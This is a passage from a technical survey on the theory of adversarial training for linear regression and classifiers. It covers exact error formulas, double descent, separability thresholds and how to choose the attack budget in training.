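In practice, θ₀ is unknown and the model is trained on n noisy examples. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani calculated the risks of the trained weights from just two quantities, the weights' distance from θ₀ and their length. The proof uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces the n × d matrix of random inputs with two random vectors. The training problem then reduces to a minimisation and maximisation over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the risks of models trained by gradient descent were close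 to the predicted values.

With the test budget fixed at 0.5, the researchers varied the training budget and plotted the resulting pairs of risks as a trade-off curve for each value of n/d. These curves lie above the Pareto curve and approach it as n/d grows, and the researchers proved that some training budget reaches each Pareto point in the limit. This is reassuring because the training objective is not defined in terms of the Pareto curve. With unlimited data per dimension, the average training loss becomes the robust risk at the training budget, so setting ε_train equal to ε_test gives the most robust linear model. Smaller training budgets give the rest of the curve.

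With less data, adversarial training also affects the standard risk by acting as a penalty on large weights. This penalty makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the sample but pulls them away from their true values. When n/d is below 1, the first effect is stronger, and the standard risk falls as the training budget rises from small to moderate values. The fall becomes steeper as n/d approaches 1.

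When n/d is above 1, the benefit fades. Write ρ for n/d. If the signal and noise power are both 1, the formula that Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani derived for small training budgets simplifies to

standard risk ≈ ρ/(ρ − 1) − 2√(2/π) · ρ/(ρ − 1)² · ε_train.

With two examples per dimension (n/d = 2), the standard risk is 2 at zero budget and initially falls by 3.2 per unit of budget. With ten, it is 1.11 at zero budget and initially falls by only 0.2 per unit. The curve soon turns upward, and adversarial training becomes harmful at a budget of about 0.15. At every finite n/d above 1, a small enough budget still lowers the standard risk if the labels are noisy, so adversarial training doesn't switch from helpful to harmful at one particular ratio. As data accumulates, though, the useful range of budgets shrinks and the gain becomes negligible.

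This agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues had seen in neural networks, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy only when examples were few. It also separates two causes of the change in standard risk that were hard to tell apart in experiments. One is the finite sample, whose effect changes with n/d. The other is the trade-off along the Pareto curve, which remains with infinite data. Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase has only the first cause, because its true function is already robust.

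### Double descent

The standard risk peaks when the numbers of examples and dimensions are about equal. The peak is easiest to see with ordinary least squares, which is adversarial training with a budget of zero. If there are more examples than dimensions, one weight vector fits the data best. If there are fewer, infinitely many fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest. In both cases the standard risk and weight size have known limits, which can be put into the formula for robust risk. The table again assumes signal and noise power of 1 and a test budget of 0.5.

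| n/d | Standard risk | N² | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.21 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| 0.9 | 10.10 | 9.90 | 20.55 |
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 22.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.28 |

At n = d, exactly one weight vector fits all the labels, noise included. The inputs hardly vary in some directions, so fitting the noise there takes very large weights, and both risks go to infinity. The noise averages out when there are more examples. When there are fewer, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the shortest one doesn't need such large weights. Collecting more data can therefore increase both risks. Going from n/d = 0.1 to n/d = 0.9 multiplies the standard risk by five and the robust risk by eight.

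The name "double descent" comes from plotting risk against model size. In many models, risk first falls as the model can represent more of the pattern, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit every label, and then falls again. The linear model in this problem can represent the true rule at any size, so the least-squares curve has no first fall. The second fall is also less useful than in other settings, because as d/n grows the standard risk only comes down to 2, the risk of always predicting zero. The lowest risk is on the other side of the peak, where data is plentiful.

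Adversarial training sharply reduces the risk near n = d and also moves the peak. At small training budgets, the peak stays close to n = d. As the budget increases, the peak shifts to larger d/n, or fewer examples per dimension. This is probably because a larger budget penalises large weights more heavily, so fitting all the labels is worthwhile only with more spare dimensions. An engineer with slightly fewer examples than dimensions could be near the peak at one budget and far from it at another.

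Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani plotted only the standard risk. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* explains why the robust risk should behave similarly. The robust risk is within a factor of two of R + ε_test²N², and both R and N² typically show double descent, so the robust risk should have a peak too.

### Beyond isotropic inputs and ℓ2 attacks

The 2020 result covers one loss, one attack norm and inputs that vary equally in all directions. Its training objective has no regularisation other than the attack. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) found that a two-stage version of adversarial training shows double descent without an added ℓ2 penalty and performs better with one, so the attack alone does not always regularise enough.

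Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. For ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) showed that the most robust linear model has weights

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σθ₀.

This is the form of a ridge regression solution, which shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs vary least. If Σ is the identity matrix, all directions shrink equally and the result is θ₀/(1 + λ), a point on the Pareto curve. Setting the derivative of the robust risk to zero gives

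λ = (ε_test² + √(2/π) ε_test √R/N) / (1 + √(2/π) ε_test N/√R).

R and N depend on the weights, which depend on λ, so the equation has to be solved numerically. In the example above, λ is about 0.93.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, extended the analysis to any attack norm. The formula for robust risk stays the same, except that the dual norm of the weights replaces their ℓ2 norm. They gave up exactness to get a simpler answer: up to a constant factor, the most robust model is the one that minimises

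(excess standard risk) + ε_test² (dual norm of the weights)².

For ℓ2 attacks, this means choosing λ = ε_test². In the example, that gives λ = 0.25 and s = 0.8. This λ differs from the optimal value by a factor of almost four, but the robust risk of 1.85 is only 5% above the optimum of 1.76.

The simpler formula shows when accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose that the inputs' variance in the k-th direction falls as k^(−β), with β above 1, and the square of the true weight in that direction falls as k^(−b). The signal power is the sum of k^(−β−b), which stays finite as dimensions are added. The squared length of the true weights is the sum of k^(−b), which stays finite only if b is above 1. Otherwise, many directions that hardly matter for prediction together let an attacker change the model's output greatly. Dohmatob and Scetbon found that accurate models are also robust when b is above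 1, but that greater accuracy reduces robustness when b is between 0 and 1. If β = 2 and b = 0.5, for example, reducing the excess standard risk by a factor of 1,000 eventually raises the attack's contribution to the robust risk about tenfold.

More data makes this worse for ordinary least squares. In simulations with 10,000 dimensions, the fitted weights approached the true weights as n grew, so their robust risk approached that of the true weights. That risk was close to the lowest possible when b was above 1 and far from it when b was below 1.

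The choice of norm can create the same conflict even when all input directions have equal variance. If the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their ℓ2 norm never exceeds 1.3, but their ℓ1 norm grows like log d and passes 14 at a million dimensions. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes each input coordinate by 0.07 can then shift the true model's prediction by 1. Dropping the small weights removes most of this vulnerability and reduces accuracy only slightly.

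Dohmatob and Scetbon also applied their theory to kernel regression, a stand-in for very wide neural networks, on the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They estimated b at 0.038 for MNIST and 0.16 for Fashion-MNIST, which would make a trade-off unavoidable. This is weak evidence about image classifiers, because the calculation assumes that the kernel's features are Gaussian and that the attacker can change them directly, whereas a real attacker changes pixels.

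Their results describe the best linear models under each attack, but not the model that adversarial training finds at a given n/d. They also remark that the method behind the 2020 result gives no analytic formulas beyond ℓ2 attacks and isotropic inputs.

In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) drop the requirement of Gaussian inputs and allow any attack norm. They also let the attacker distribute a shared budget unevenly across the training examples. Equal budgets for all examples give ordinary adversarial training. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a limit on the average squared budget gives the square-root Lasso, an established regression method with an ℓ1 penalty. For this whole family of methods, they prove an upper bound on the error in recovering the true rule's outputs on the training inputs. The bound shrinks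 at a rate of 1/√n, or 1/n if the true weights are sparse and the inputs meet further conditions. The training budget must shrink as n grows, but an engineer can set it without knowing the noise level.

Sabelli also gives exact results for Gaussian inputs, and follows training step by step when each example is used only once. For ℓ2 attacks and inputs with any covariance, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both adjust during training. If training converges, the final weights are again a ridge regression solution. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees this in adversarial training.

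## Linear classification from 2020: how the exact error is calculated

Exact formulas for classification followed the regression result within months. In October 2020, two groups (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis; Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi) derived the standard and robust errors of an adversarially trained linear classifier in the proportional limit. Both assumed Gaussian inputs and a convex, decreasing loss such as the hinge, logistic or exponential loss, and relied on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, as the regression analysis had. The regression analysis could use squared error for both training and testing. In classification, the surrogate loss used for training differs from the classification error, so the direction of the trained weights has to be calculated before the error rate.

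### Two models of labelled data

The Gaussian mixture is the pair of Gaussian clouds that Schmidt and colleagues had studied. An input with label y is x = yμ + z, where μ is the class mean and z is noise.

In a generalised linear model, all inputs are drawn from a single Gaussian centred on zero, and the label depends on the true score ⟨x, θ*⟩. With a logistic link, the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With a sign link, the label is the sign of the score, so a classifier that uses θ* makes no errors on unperturbed inputs.

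Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyse only the mixture, and let the noise vary more in some directions than in others, provided that μ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Taheri and colleagues analyse both models without that restriction and add a ridge penalty, r‖θ‖₂², to the training objective. Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples below use the simplest case, a mixture with independent noise of variance 1 in each input, a class mean of length 1, and no ridge penalty.

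### Three numbers determine the robust error

A trained classifier's robust error depends on only three numbers, however many weights it has. The first two are the size a of the component of the weights θ along the true direction and the length b of the component perpendicular to it. The third is the dual norm ‖θ‖_q, which determines how much margin the attacker can remove.

For the mixture, the margin of a new point is ⟨μ, θ⟩ + y⟨z, θ⟩. Its average is a, because μ has length 1, and its variance is a² + b². The attacker lowers it by ε_test‖θ‖_q. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. Then

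robust error = Q( (a − ε_test ‖θ‖_q) / √(a² + b²) ).

Under ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is √(a² + b²), so it cancels. What remains is a/√(a² + b²), the cosine of the angle between the weights and the class mean:

robust error = Q(cosine − ε_test).

A perfectly aligned classifier has a cosine of 1, which gives a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 30.9% at ε_test = 0.5. With a cosine of 0.6, the errors are 27.4% and 46.0%. A larger cosine lowers both errors, so the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust, and there is no Pareto curve like the one in regression. In regression, shrinking the weights traded accuracy for robustness, but multiplying a classifier's weights by a positive constant changes neither its labels nor its robust error.

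Under ℓ∞ attacks, the third number can change the robust error even when the other two stay the same. Suppose d is 10,000, the weights point along μ, and the attacker can move each input by 0.5/√d. If μ has equal entries, the ℓ1 norm is 100 and the robust error is again 30.9%. If all of μ is in one coordinate, the ℓ1 norm is 1 and the robust error is 16.0%, barely above the standard error.

In the generalised linear model, let S be the true score, scaled to variance 1, and let G be an independent standard Gaussian variable. The margin of a new point is aSy + bG, and the robust error is the probability that this margin falls below ε_test‖θ‖_q. With a sign link and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the true rule has a standard error of zero and a robust error of 38.3%. All of that robust error comes from inputs so close to the true boundary that the attacker can move them across it, which changes their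 correct label. A classifier whose cosine with the true rule is 0.6 has a standard error of 29.5% and a robust error of 51.4%.

### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

The remaining step is to find a, b and ‖θ‖_q for the weights that adversarial training produces. This is difficult because the weights depend on every random number in the training data, and 4,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions contain eight million of them.

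Both groups start by rewriting the objective so that the data enter in a simple way. They give each training margin its own variable vᵢ and add a multiplier λᵢ that enforces its value:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(vᵢ − ε_train‖θ‖_q) + λᵢ( yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ − vᵢ ) ].

Training minimises this over θ and v after maximising over λ. If some vᵢ differed from the actual margin, the maximum over λᵢ would be infinite, so the minimum is the same as before. The dual norm had just removed one maximisation, but adding this one makes the random inputs appear only in a product of λ, the data matrix and θ.

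Yehoram Gordon proved in 1985 an inequality that compares two random problems of this kind. Let Z be an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, g and h Gaussian vectors with n and d entries, and Γ any function that doesn't involve Z, g or h. The two problems are to minimise over w and maximise over λ

λᵀZw + Γ(w, λ), and

‖w‖₂ gᵀλ + ‖λ‖₂ hᵀw + Γ(w, λ).

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem strengthens Gordon's result when Γ is convex in w and concave in λ, and w and λ range over bounded convex sets. For any number ν and any t > 0, the probability that the optimal value of the matrix problem differs from ν by more than t is at most twice the corresponding probability for the vector problem. So if the optimal value of the vector problem converges to ν as the dimensions grow, the optimal value of the matrix problem does too. Under somewhat stricter convexity conditions, quantities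 such as the length of the optimal w also converge to the same limits in both problems. The individual weights may differ, but the error doesn't depend on them. In the example, the vector problem has 6,000 random numbers, while the matrix problem has eight million.

The theorem requires Z to be independent of everything in Γ, including the labels. In the generalised linear model, the labels depend on the inputs, but only through the inputs' component along the true direction. The proofs therefore keep that component separate and apply the theorem to the rest of the data, which is independent of the labels.

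For the mixture under ℓ2 attacks, the vector problem has a simple interpretation once λ and the direction of the across component have taken their optimal values. The margin of a new point is a + √(a² + b²)·G. Each training margin behaves like the margin of a new point plus an adjustment Aᵢ. Training can choose the adjustments freely, as long as

average of Aᵢ² ≤ b² · d/n.

This condition describes overfitting. The across component lets training raise the margins of the examples it has seen, but it only adds noise on new data. When b = 0.8, a typical adjustment can be about 0.4 with four examples per dimension, but only 0.08 with 100.

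### What the loss contributes

Training spends its adjustments where they reduce the loss most, so the shape of the loss determines how they are distributed. Suppose that a training point has margin x before adjustment, with the attack already subtracted, and that moving it to v costs (x − v)²/(2κ). The lowest total of loss and cost is

M(x; κ) = min over v of [ L(v) + (x − v)²/(2κ) ],

which mathematicians call the Moreau envelope of L. A small κ makes adjustments expensive, and the envelope is then close to the loss itself. A large κ makes them cheap. The loss affects the final error only through this envelope.

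For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v), the minimum depends on where x lies.

| Margin x | Adjustment v − x | Envelope M(x; κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |
| between 1 − κ and 1 | 1 − x | (1 − x)²/(2κ) |
| below 1 − κ | κ | 1 − x − κ/2 |

With hinge loss and κ = 0.5, a point at 0.8 moves up to 1, and its loss of 0.2 becomes an envelope value of 0.04. A point at 0 moves up to 0.5, and its loss of 1 becomes an envelope value of 0.75. Points above 1 stay where they are. With squared loss, (1 − v)², the envelope is (1 − x)²/(1 + 2κ), and every point moves towards 1, including those above it.

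### The scalar equations

The random vectors average out as the dimensions grow, and the whole training problem becomes a search over three numbers. For the mixture under ℓ2 attacks, write s for the length of the weights, √(a² + b²). The limit is

min over a and b, max over κ, of E[ M(a − ε_train s + sG; κ) ] − (b²/2κ) · d/n,

where E is the average over the Gaussian variable G. Setting the derivatives to zero gives three equations for the adjustment A:

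E[A²] = b² · d/n,

E[A] = a · d/n,

E[A(ε_train − G)] = s · d/n.

The calculation is easy to check with unlimited data. As n/d goes to infinity, adjustments become impossible and the envelope turns into the loss. With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), Taheri and colleagues could then calculate the average by hand, which reduces the problem to minimising ε_train s − a + s²/2. The across component only increases this expression, so b = 0. For any training budget below 1, the best a is 1 − ε_train, the weights point exactly along the class mean, and the robust error is Q(1 − ε_test). When ε_test is below 1, no classifier can do better on this mixture. At a training budget of 1 or more, the best weights are all zero and the classifier makes no prediction.

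With limited data, the equations have to be solved numerically. For hinge loss, five examples per dimension and a training budget of 0.5, the solution is a ≈ 1.16, b ≈ 0.66 and κ ≈ 0.39. The cosine is 0.87, so the standard error is 19.3%, and the robust error at ε_test = 0.5 is 35.6%.

Analysing attacks in the ℓ∞ norm takes more variables, because a and b don't determine the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Earlier analyses of ordinary training could rotate the coordinates to put the true direction along the first axis, but an ℓ∞ attack treats each input separately, so a rotation changes the problem. Taheri and colleagues make ε_train‖θ‖₁ a separate variable, add a multiplier to enforce its value, and end up with eight scalars. The answer then depends on how the entries of the true direction are distributed, whereas under ℓ2 attacks it depends only on that direction's length. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's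 formulas agreed closely with simulations in 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 runs.

An exact error isn't necessarily a low one. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared adversarial training with simply averaging the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. That average is μ plus noise of squared length d/n, so its cosine is

√( (n/d) / (1 + n/d) ).

At n/d = 5 this is 0.91, better than the 0.87 from adversarial training with hinge loss. In the paper's plots, averaging was also more robust to ℓ2 attacks, usually by a small amount. Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training was better once the budget passed a level that depended on n/d. The strength of an ℓ1 attack depends on the largest weight, and averaging fails completely against these attacks in high dimensions because its largest noisy weight keeps growing relative to the others.

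### The robust separability threshold

The equations above have no finite solution when the data are too scarce. If some classifier keeps every attacked training margin positive, scaling up its weights increases all those margins in proportion. This always lowers the logistic or exponential loss, so the weights grow without bound. Both groups call such data robustly separable.

The limit on adjustments shows when this happens under ℓ2 attacks. Take weights of length 1 with cosine c. A training point's margin before adjustment is c + G, and it has to reach at least ε_train. If it falls short, the adjustment must be ε_train − c − G. The average squared adjustment can be at most (1 − c²)·d/n, so a robust separator exists as long as n/d is below

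max over c of (1 − c²) / E[ ((ε_train − c − G)₊)² ],

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. This is Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's threshold, rewritten in terms of the cosine. They proved that the transition is sharp. In the proportional limit, the probability that the data are robustly separable is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

| Training budget | Threshold n/d |
|---|---|
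| 0 | 3.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

If the classes had the same mean and there were no attack, the threshold would be two examples per dimension, since a linear classifier can usually fit random labels below that ratio. A difference between the class means raises the threshold by making the data easier to separate, while an attack lowers it. With 1,000 input dimensions and an attack budget of 0.5, a set of 1,300 examples is almost certainly robustly separable, but a set of 1,700 almost certainly isn't.

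For other attack norms, the threshold also depends on the direction of the class mean. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi express it through the spherical width of a set of allowed weights, which is the average distance the set extends in a random direction. Below the threshold, they calculate the error from a separate scalar problem for the direction in which the weights grow under gradient descent. A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite, so the formulas of Taheri and colleagues apply on both sides of the threshold.

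For the generalised linear model, Taheri and colleagues conjectured that a similar threshold exists and expected their method to yield a proof. They also conjectured that, without a ridge penalty, the scalar problem has a solution exactly when the data aren't robustly separable. Earlier work had established the threshold for ordinary separability in this model, and an attack can only lower it, because every robust separator is also an ordinary one. The change can be large with the sign link, where the true rule separates any number of examples without an attack but fails on about 38% of them with a budget of 0.5.

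### No double descent with hinge loss

In regression, the error of least squares rose sharply where the model could just fit every label. The separability threshold is the corresponding point in classification, but the error has no peak there. Taheri and colleagues plotted both errors for hinge loss and found that they kept falling as n/d grew, with a second sharp drop just after the threshold. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw the same steady improvement in standard accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Both groups relied on plots of the exact formulas, and neither proved that a peak can never occur.

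The equations for hinge loss give the following errors under ℓ2 attacks when both budgets are 0.5. The first row uses the direction that gradient descent approaches on separable data.

| n/d | Cosine | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 30.8% | 49.9% |
| 1.51 (threshold) | 0.56 | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 24.5% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 19.3% | 35.6% |
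| 10 | 0.93 | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| unlimited | 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The weight vector becomes very long near the threshold, as it did in regression. But its length doesn't affect the classifier's errors, and the cosine stays well above zero.

The loss explains this, because least squares does have a peak on the same classification problem. When a model fits the labels +1 and −1 by ordinary least squares, without an attack, its standard error is 34% at n/d = 0.5, 50% at n = d and 28% at n/d = 2. Squared loss penalises any training margin other than 1, so the model must reduce large margins as well as increase small ones. Near n = d, this requires an enormous across component, and the cosine falls to zero. Hinge loss doesn't penalise large margins, so a perfect fit requires a much smaller across component.

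The experiments also make double descent less likely by keeping the class mean the same length as d grows, so each extra input dilutes the signal without adding to it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out that other researchers had found double descent in ordinary classification when the model uses only some of the relevant inputs. Enlarging such a model adds signal as well as weights. The two expected their method to cover that case under attack but didn't work it out. These curves therefore don't show that adding informative inputs always raises the error.

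### How far the Gaussian assumption can be relaxed

These formulas all use the fact that a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent inputs is nearly Gaussian whatever their distribution, as long as a few large weights don't dominate it. The same errors might therefore hold for many other kinds of data, which is the universality mentioned earlier.

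Taheri and colleagues tested this by replacing the Gaussian noise in each input with a coin flip between −1 and +1. Under an ℓ∞ attack with both budgets at 1, the simulated errors matched the Gaussian theory. They conjectured that their formulas hold for all sub-Gaussian inputs, meaning those whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's.

Results on ordinary training make the conjecture plausible. Montanari and Saeed, in *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022), compared several kinds of non-Gaussian data with Gaussian data of the same covariance and found that training and test errors agreed very closely. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) extends such theorems to mixtures and, under conditions on the weights, to images from a conditional generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. The attack term ε‖θ‖_q doesn't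 involve the inputs, so there is no obvious reason for universality to fail under attack, but this is an argument by analogy and doesn't prove the conjecture.

Universality fails when one input carries most of the signal. Suppose the whole class mean sits in one coordinate, the noise takes one of two values with equal probability, and the classifier uses only that coordinate. The margin is then either 0 or 2, and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 causes an error on half of the points, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 30.9%. The limit theorems of both groups exclude this case because they require the signal to be spread over many inputs.

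Dependence between inputs can also make the Gaussian prediction wrong, even when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) constructs an example in which one random factor multiplies a whole block of inputs. Gaussian vectors in high dimensions all have almost the same length, but this block is long for some examples and short for others, and a prediction based on the matching Gaussian data is too optimistic. The prediction can also be too pessimistic. If half the points in the mixture have noise of standard deviation 0.5 and the other half 1.32, the average variance is still 1. A perfectly aligned classifier then has a standard error of 12.4% and a robust error of 25.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 15.9% and 30.9% for Gaussian noise. Photographs may well have this kind of dependence, since a change in contrast scales all the pixel differences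 in an image together.

Whether Gaussian data can stand in for real data also depends on the loss. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses a heuristic argument to extend the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. In its approximation, a new point's score is the sum of two independent parts. One is the score that the average trained weights would give, whose distribution depends on that of the inputs. The other comes from random variation in the weights and is Gaussian. In the paper's experiment with squared loss, Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance still predicted the model's performance, even though the score wasn't Gaussian. The prediction failed once the loss moved away from squared loss. Matching the mean and covariance of real data may therefore not be enough to predict the error of a classifier adversarially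 trained with hinge, logistic or exponential loss.

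## How error depends on the training and test budgets

For linear classifiers, training against attacks of the size expected at test time is often the wrong choice. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri and colleagues fixed the test budget at 0.5 or 0.9 and varied the training budget for several values of n/d. The best training budget was usually larger than the test budget, and it fell as the amount of data grew.

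The experiments used hinge loss with a tiny ridge penalty, ℓ∞ attacks and a mixture of two Gaussians in 200 dimensions, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The entries of the class mean were drawn at random from a Gaussian, so some coordinates carried much more signal than others. Because the ℓ∞ budget is divided by √d, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move each coordinate by only 0.035, against noise with a standard deviation of 1.

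Schmidt and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from large training budgets in neural networks, but couldn't explain it. In the linear model, the explanation starts with the case of unlimited data.

### The best possible robust classifier

In 2019, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal found the lowest robust error that any classifier, linear or not, can reach on two equally common Gaussian clouds. Dan and colleagues restated the result in terms of z, the shift within the budget by which an attacker brings the class means μ and −μ closest together. If the noise has variance 1 in every input, the lowest robust error is

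Q( ‖μ − z‖₂ ),

where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The best classifier is linear, with weights μ − z.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the attacker moves each mean straight towards the other. The shifted mean μ − z is a shorter copy of μ, so the same classifier is best at every test budget smaller than the length of μ. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker can subtract up to ε/√d from the size of every entry of μ. Entries smaller than this become zero and larger ones shrink, an operation called soft-thresholding. The best classifier therefore depends on the test budget, because a stronger attacker makes more of the weak inputs useless.

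With unlimited data, adversarial training finds these same classifiers. Among weight vectors of a given length, the average training loss depends only on

⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε_train ‖θ‖_q,

and it falls as this quantity rises. Under ℓ2 attacks, ‖θ‖_q is the length itself, so training points the weights along μ whatever the budget. The result that Taheri and colleagues proved for the exponential loss, that every training budget below 1 reaches the best possible robust error when μ has length 1, therefore also holds for the hinge and logistic losses.

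Under ℓ∞ attacks, the weights that maximise the expression are obtained by soft-thresholding μ at the training budget, ε_train. When ε_train = ε_test, these weights exactly match those of the best classifier. The table gives the errors for unlimited data and a class mean with Gaussian entries, as in the experiment.

| Training budget | Inputs ignored | Standard error | Robust error, ε_test = 0.5 | Robust error, ε_test = 0.9 |
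|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17.0% | 25.9% | 34.3% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 19.8% | 26.8% | 33.3% |

Guessing the test budget wrongly raises the error by about one percentage point here, whether the guess is 0.5 and the true budget is 0.9 or the reverse. Ignoring the attack raises it more, especially at the larger test budget.

### Why scarce data calls for a larger training budget

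With limited data, the weights also contain noise. A simplified problem shows how this noise changes the best training budget under ℓ∞ attacks. It replaces the hinge loss with the linear loss used by Min, Chen and Karbasi, and limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Adversarial training then averages the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and soft-thresholds the average at ε_train.

After multiplication by √d, each entry of this average is a true entry with variance 1 plus noise with variance d/n. A large entry is partly large by luck, and the best estimate of the true entry is the observed one divided by 1 + d/n. The most robust choice is to soft-threshold this estimate at ε_test. Thresholding the undivided average at a budget 1 + d/n times as large gives the same direction, so the best training budget is

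ε_train = ε_test (1 + d/n).

For a test budget of 0.5, the best training budget is 1.0 with one example per dimension, 0.75 with two and 0.55 with ten. The formula doesn't apply exactly to hinge loss, but the same effect probably explains why Taheri and colleagues found that the best training budget was larger than the test budget and shrank as the amount of data grew.

Under ℓ2 attacks on the same mixture, they found no such optimum, because both the standard and the robust error kept falling as the training budget rose. A larger cosine between the weights and the class mean lowers both errors, so the training budget that gives the largest cosine is best for every test budget, including zero.

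A larger budget increases the cosine because it shortens the weights. With short weights, nearly all the training margins lie on the straight, sloping part of the loss, where every example has the same influence. The trained direction then approaches the simple average of the examples, which was more accurate than ordinary hinge-loss training in the comparison by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi. For hinge loss and five examples per dimension, the scalar equations give these values:

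| Training budget | Cosine | Standard error | Robust error, ε_test = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 22.8% | 40.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 19.3% | 35.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 18.2% | 34.1% |

The improvement ends at a budget of √(1 + d/n), the length of the average, which is 1.10 in this example. At larger budgets the best weights are all zero, so the model makes no prediction. An engineer following the advice to train with the largest possible ℓ2 budget would need to stay just below √(1 + d/n).

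The benefit of adversarial training also depends on how the labels are generated. When Taheri and colleagues drew all inputs from a single distribution and labelled them by the sign of a linear score, adversarial training barely reduced the robust error at a given n/d, while adding data reduced it much more.

### The effect on unperturbed inputs

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and found that the effect on standard accuracy depends on the norm and on whether the training data are robustly separable.

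On robustly separable data, ℓ2 adversarial training has no effect on standard accuracy. Gradient descent approaches the weight direction that maximises the smallest margin under attack, divided by the norm of the weights. An ℓ2 attack reduces this normalised margin by ε_train in every direction, so the best direction is the same with or without the attack.

ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks subtract different amounts in different directions. Among weights of equal length, those concentrated on a few inputs lose least under ℓ∞ attacks, and evenly sized ones lose least under ℓ1 attacks. In the experiments, the class mean had 400 random entries of varying size, which suits neither extreme. This is probably why standard accuracy fell under both kinds of attack while the data were robustly separable.

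Once the data are no longer robustly separable, the weights stay finite and shrink as the budget grows. Under ℓ2 attacks, standard accuracy rises with the budget as long as the model still makes predictions. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, it rises and then falls, and the turning point depends on n/d. In the ℓ∞ case, smaller weights help by making training behave more like averaging, but soft-thresholding removes more and more useful inputs, and this harm eventually outweighs the benefit.

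Increasing the training budget can make separable data non-separable. This explains why, on the ℓ∞ curve, standard accuracy falls while the data are still robustly separable, rises once they no longer are, and falls again when the thresholding becomes too severe. With half an example per dimension (n/d = 0.5), the data remained separable throughout the plotted range and accuracy only fell. Taheri and colleagues found that the budget had almost no effect on standard error when n/d was very small, so the harm in that regime may be slight.

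Adversarial training may thus help even when only accuracy on unperturbed inputs matters. For ℓ∞ attacks, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that the training budget with the highest standard accuracy was large enough to make the data non-separable, and that it decreased as n/d grew. When they fixed the test budget at 0.3, the best training budget differed from 0.3 and again decreased with more data. This attack is described as ℓ∞ in the paper's text but as ℓ1 in the figure caption.

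### Why regression gives a different answer

In linear regression, ℓ2 adversarial training lowered the standard risk most clearly when there were fewer examples than dimensions. With plentiful data, it soon raised it. In classification under the same kind of attack, adversarial training had no effect when data was scarcer than the separability threshold, but helped when data was more plentiful.

The difference arises mainly because the length of the weight vector affects error in regression, where the attack's penalty on long weights limits how much the model fits noise when data are scarce. In classification on separable data, training can offset any increase in the attack budget by lengthening the weights, and a larger ℓ2 budget does not favour a different direction.

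The same property explains why regression has a turning point that ℓ2 classification lacks. Too large a budget shrinks a regression model's predictions towards zero, which raises its squared error. Shrinking a classifier's weights does not affect its error until the weights reach zero.

The two thresholds also differ, at one training example per dimension for least squares and 3.7 for the Gaussian clouds without an attack. At n/d = 2, a regression model has more data than it can fit, but a classifier can still separate its training set. Using the terms "over-parameterised" and "under-parameterised" for both settings therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

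With abundant data, the results for regression and classification are more alike. The benefit to standard accuracy fades in both, and classification under ℓ∞ attacks shows the same harm as regression under ℓ2 attacks.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

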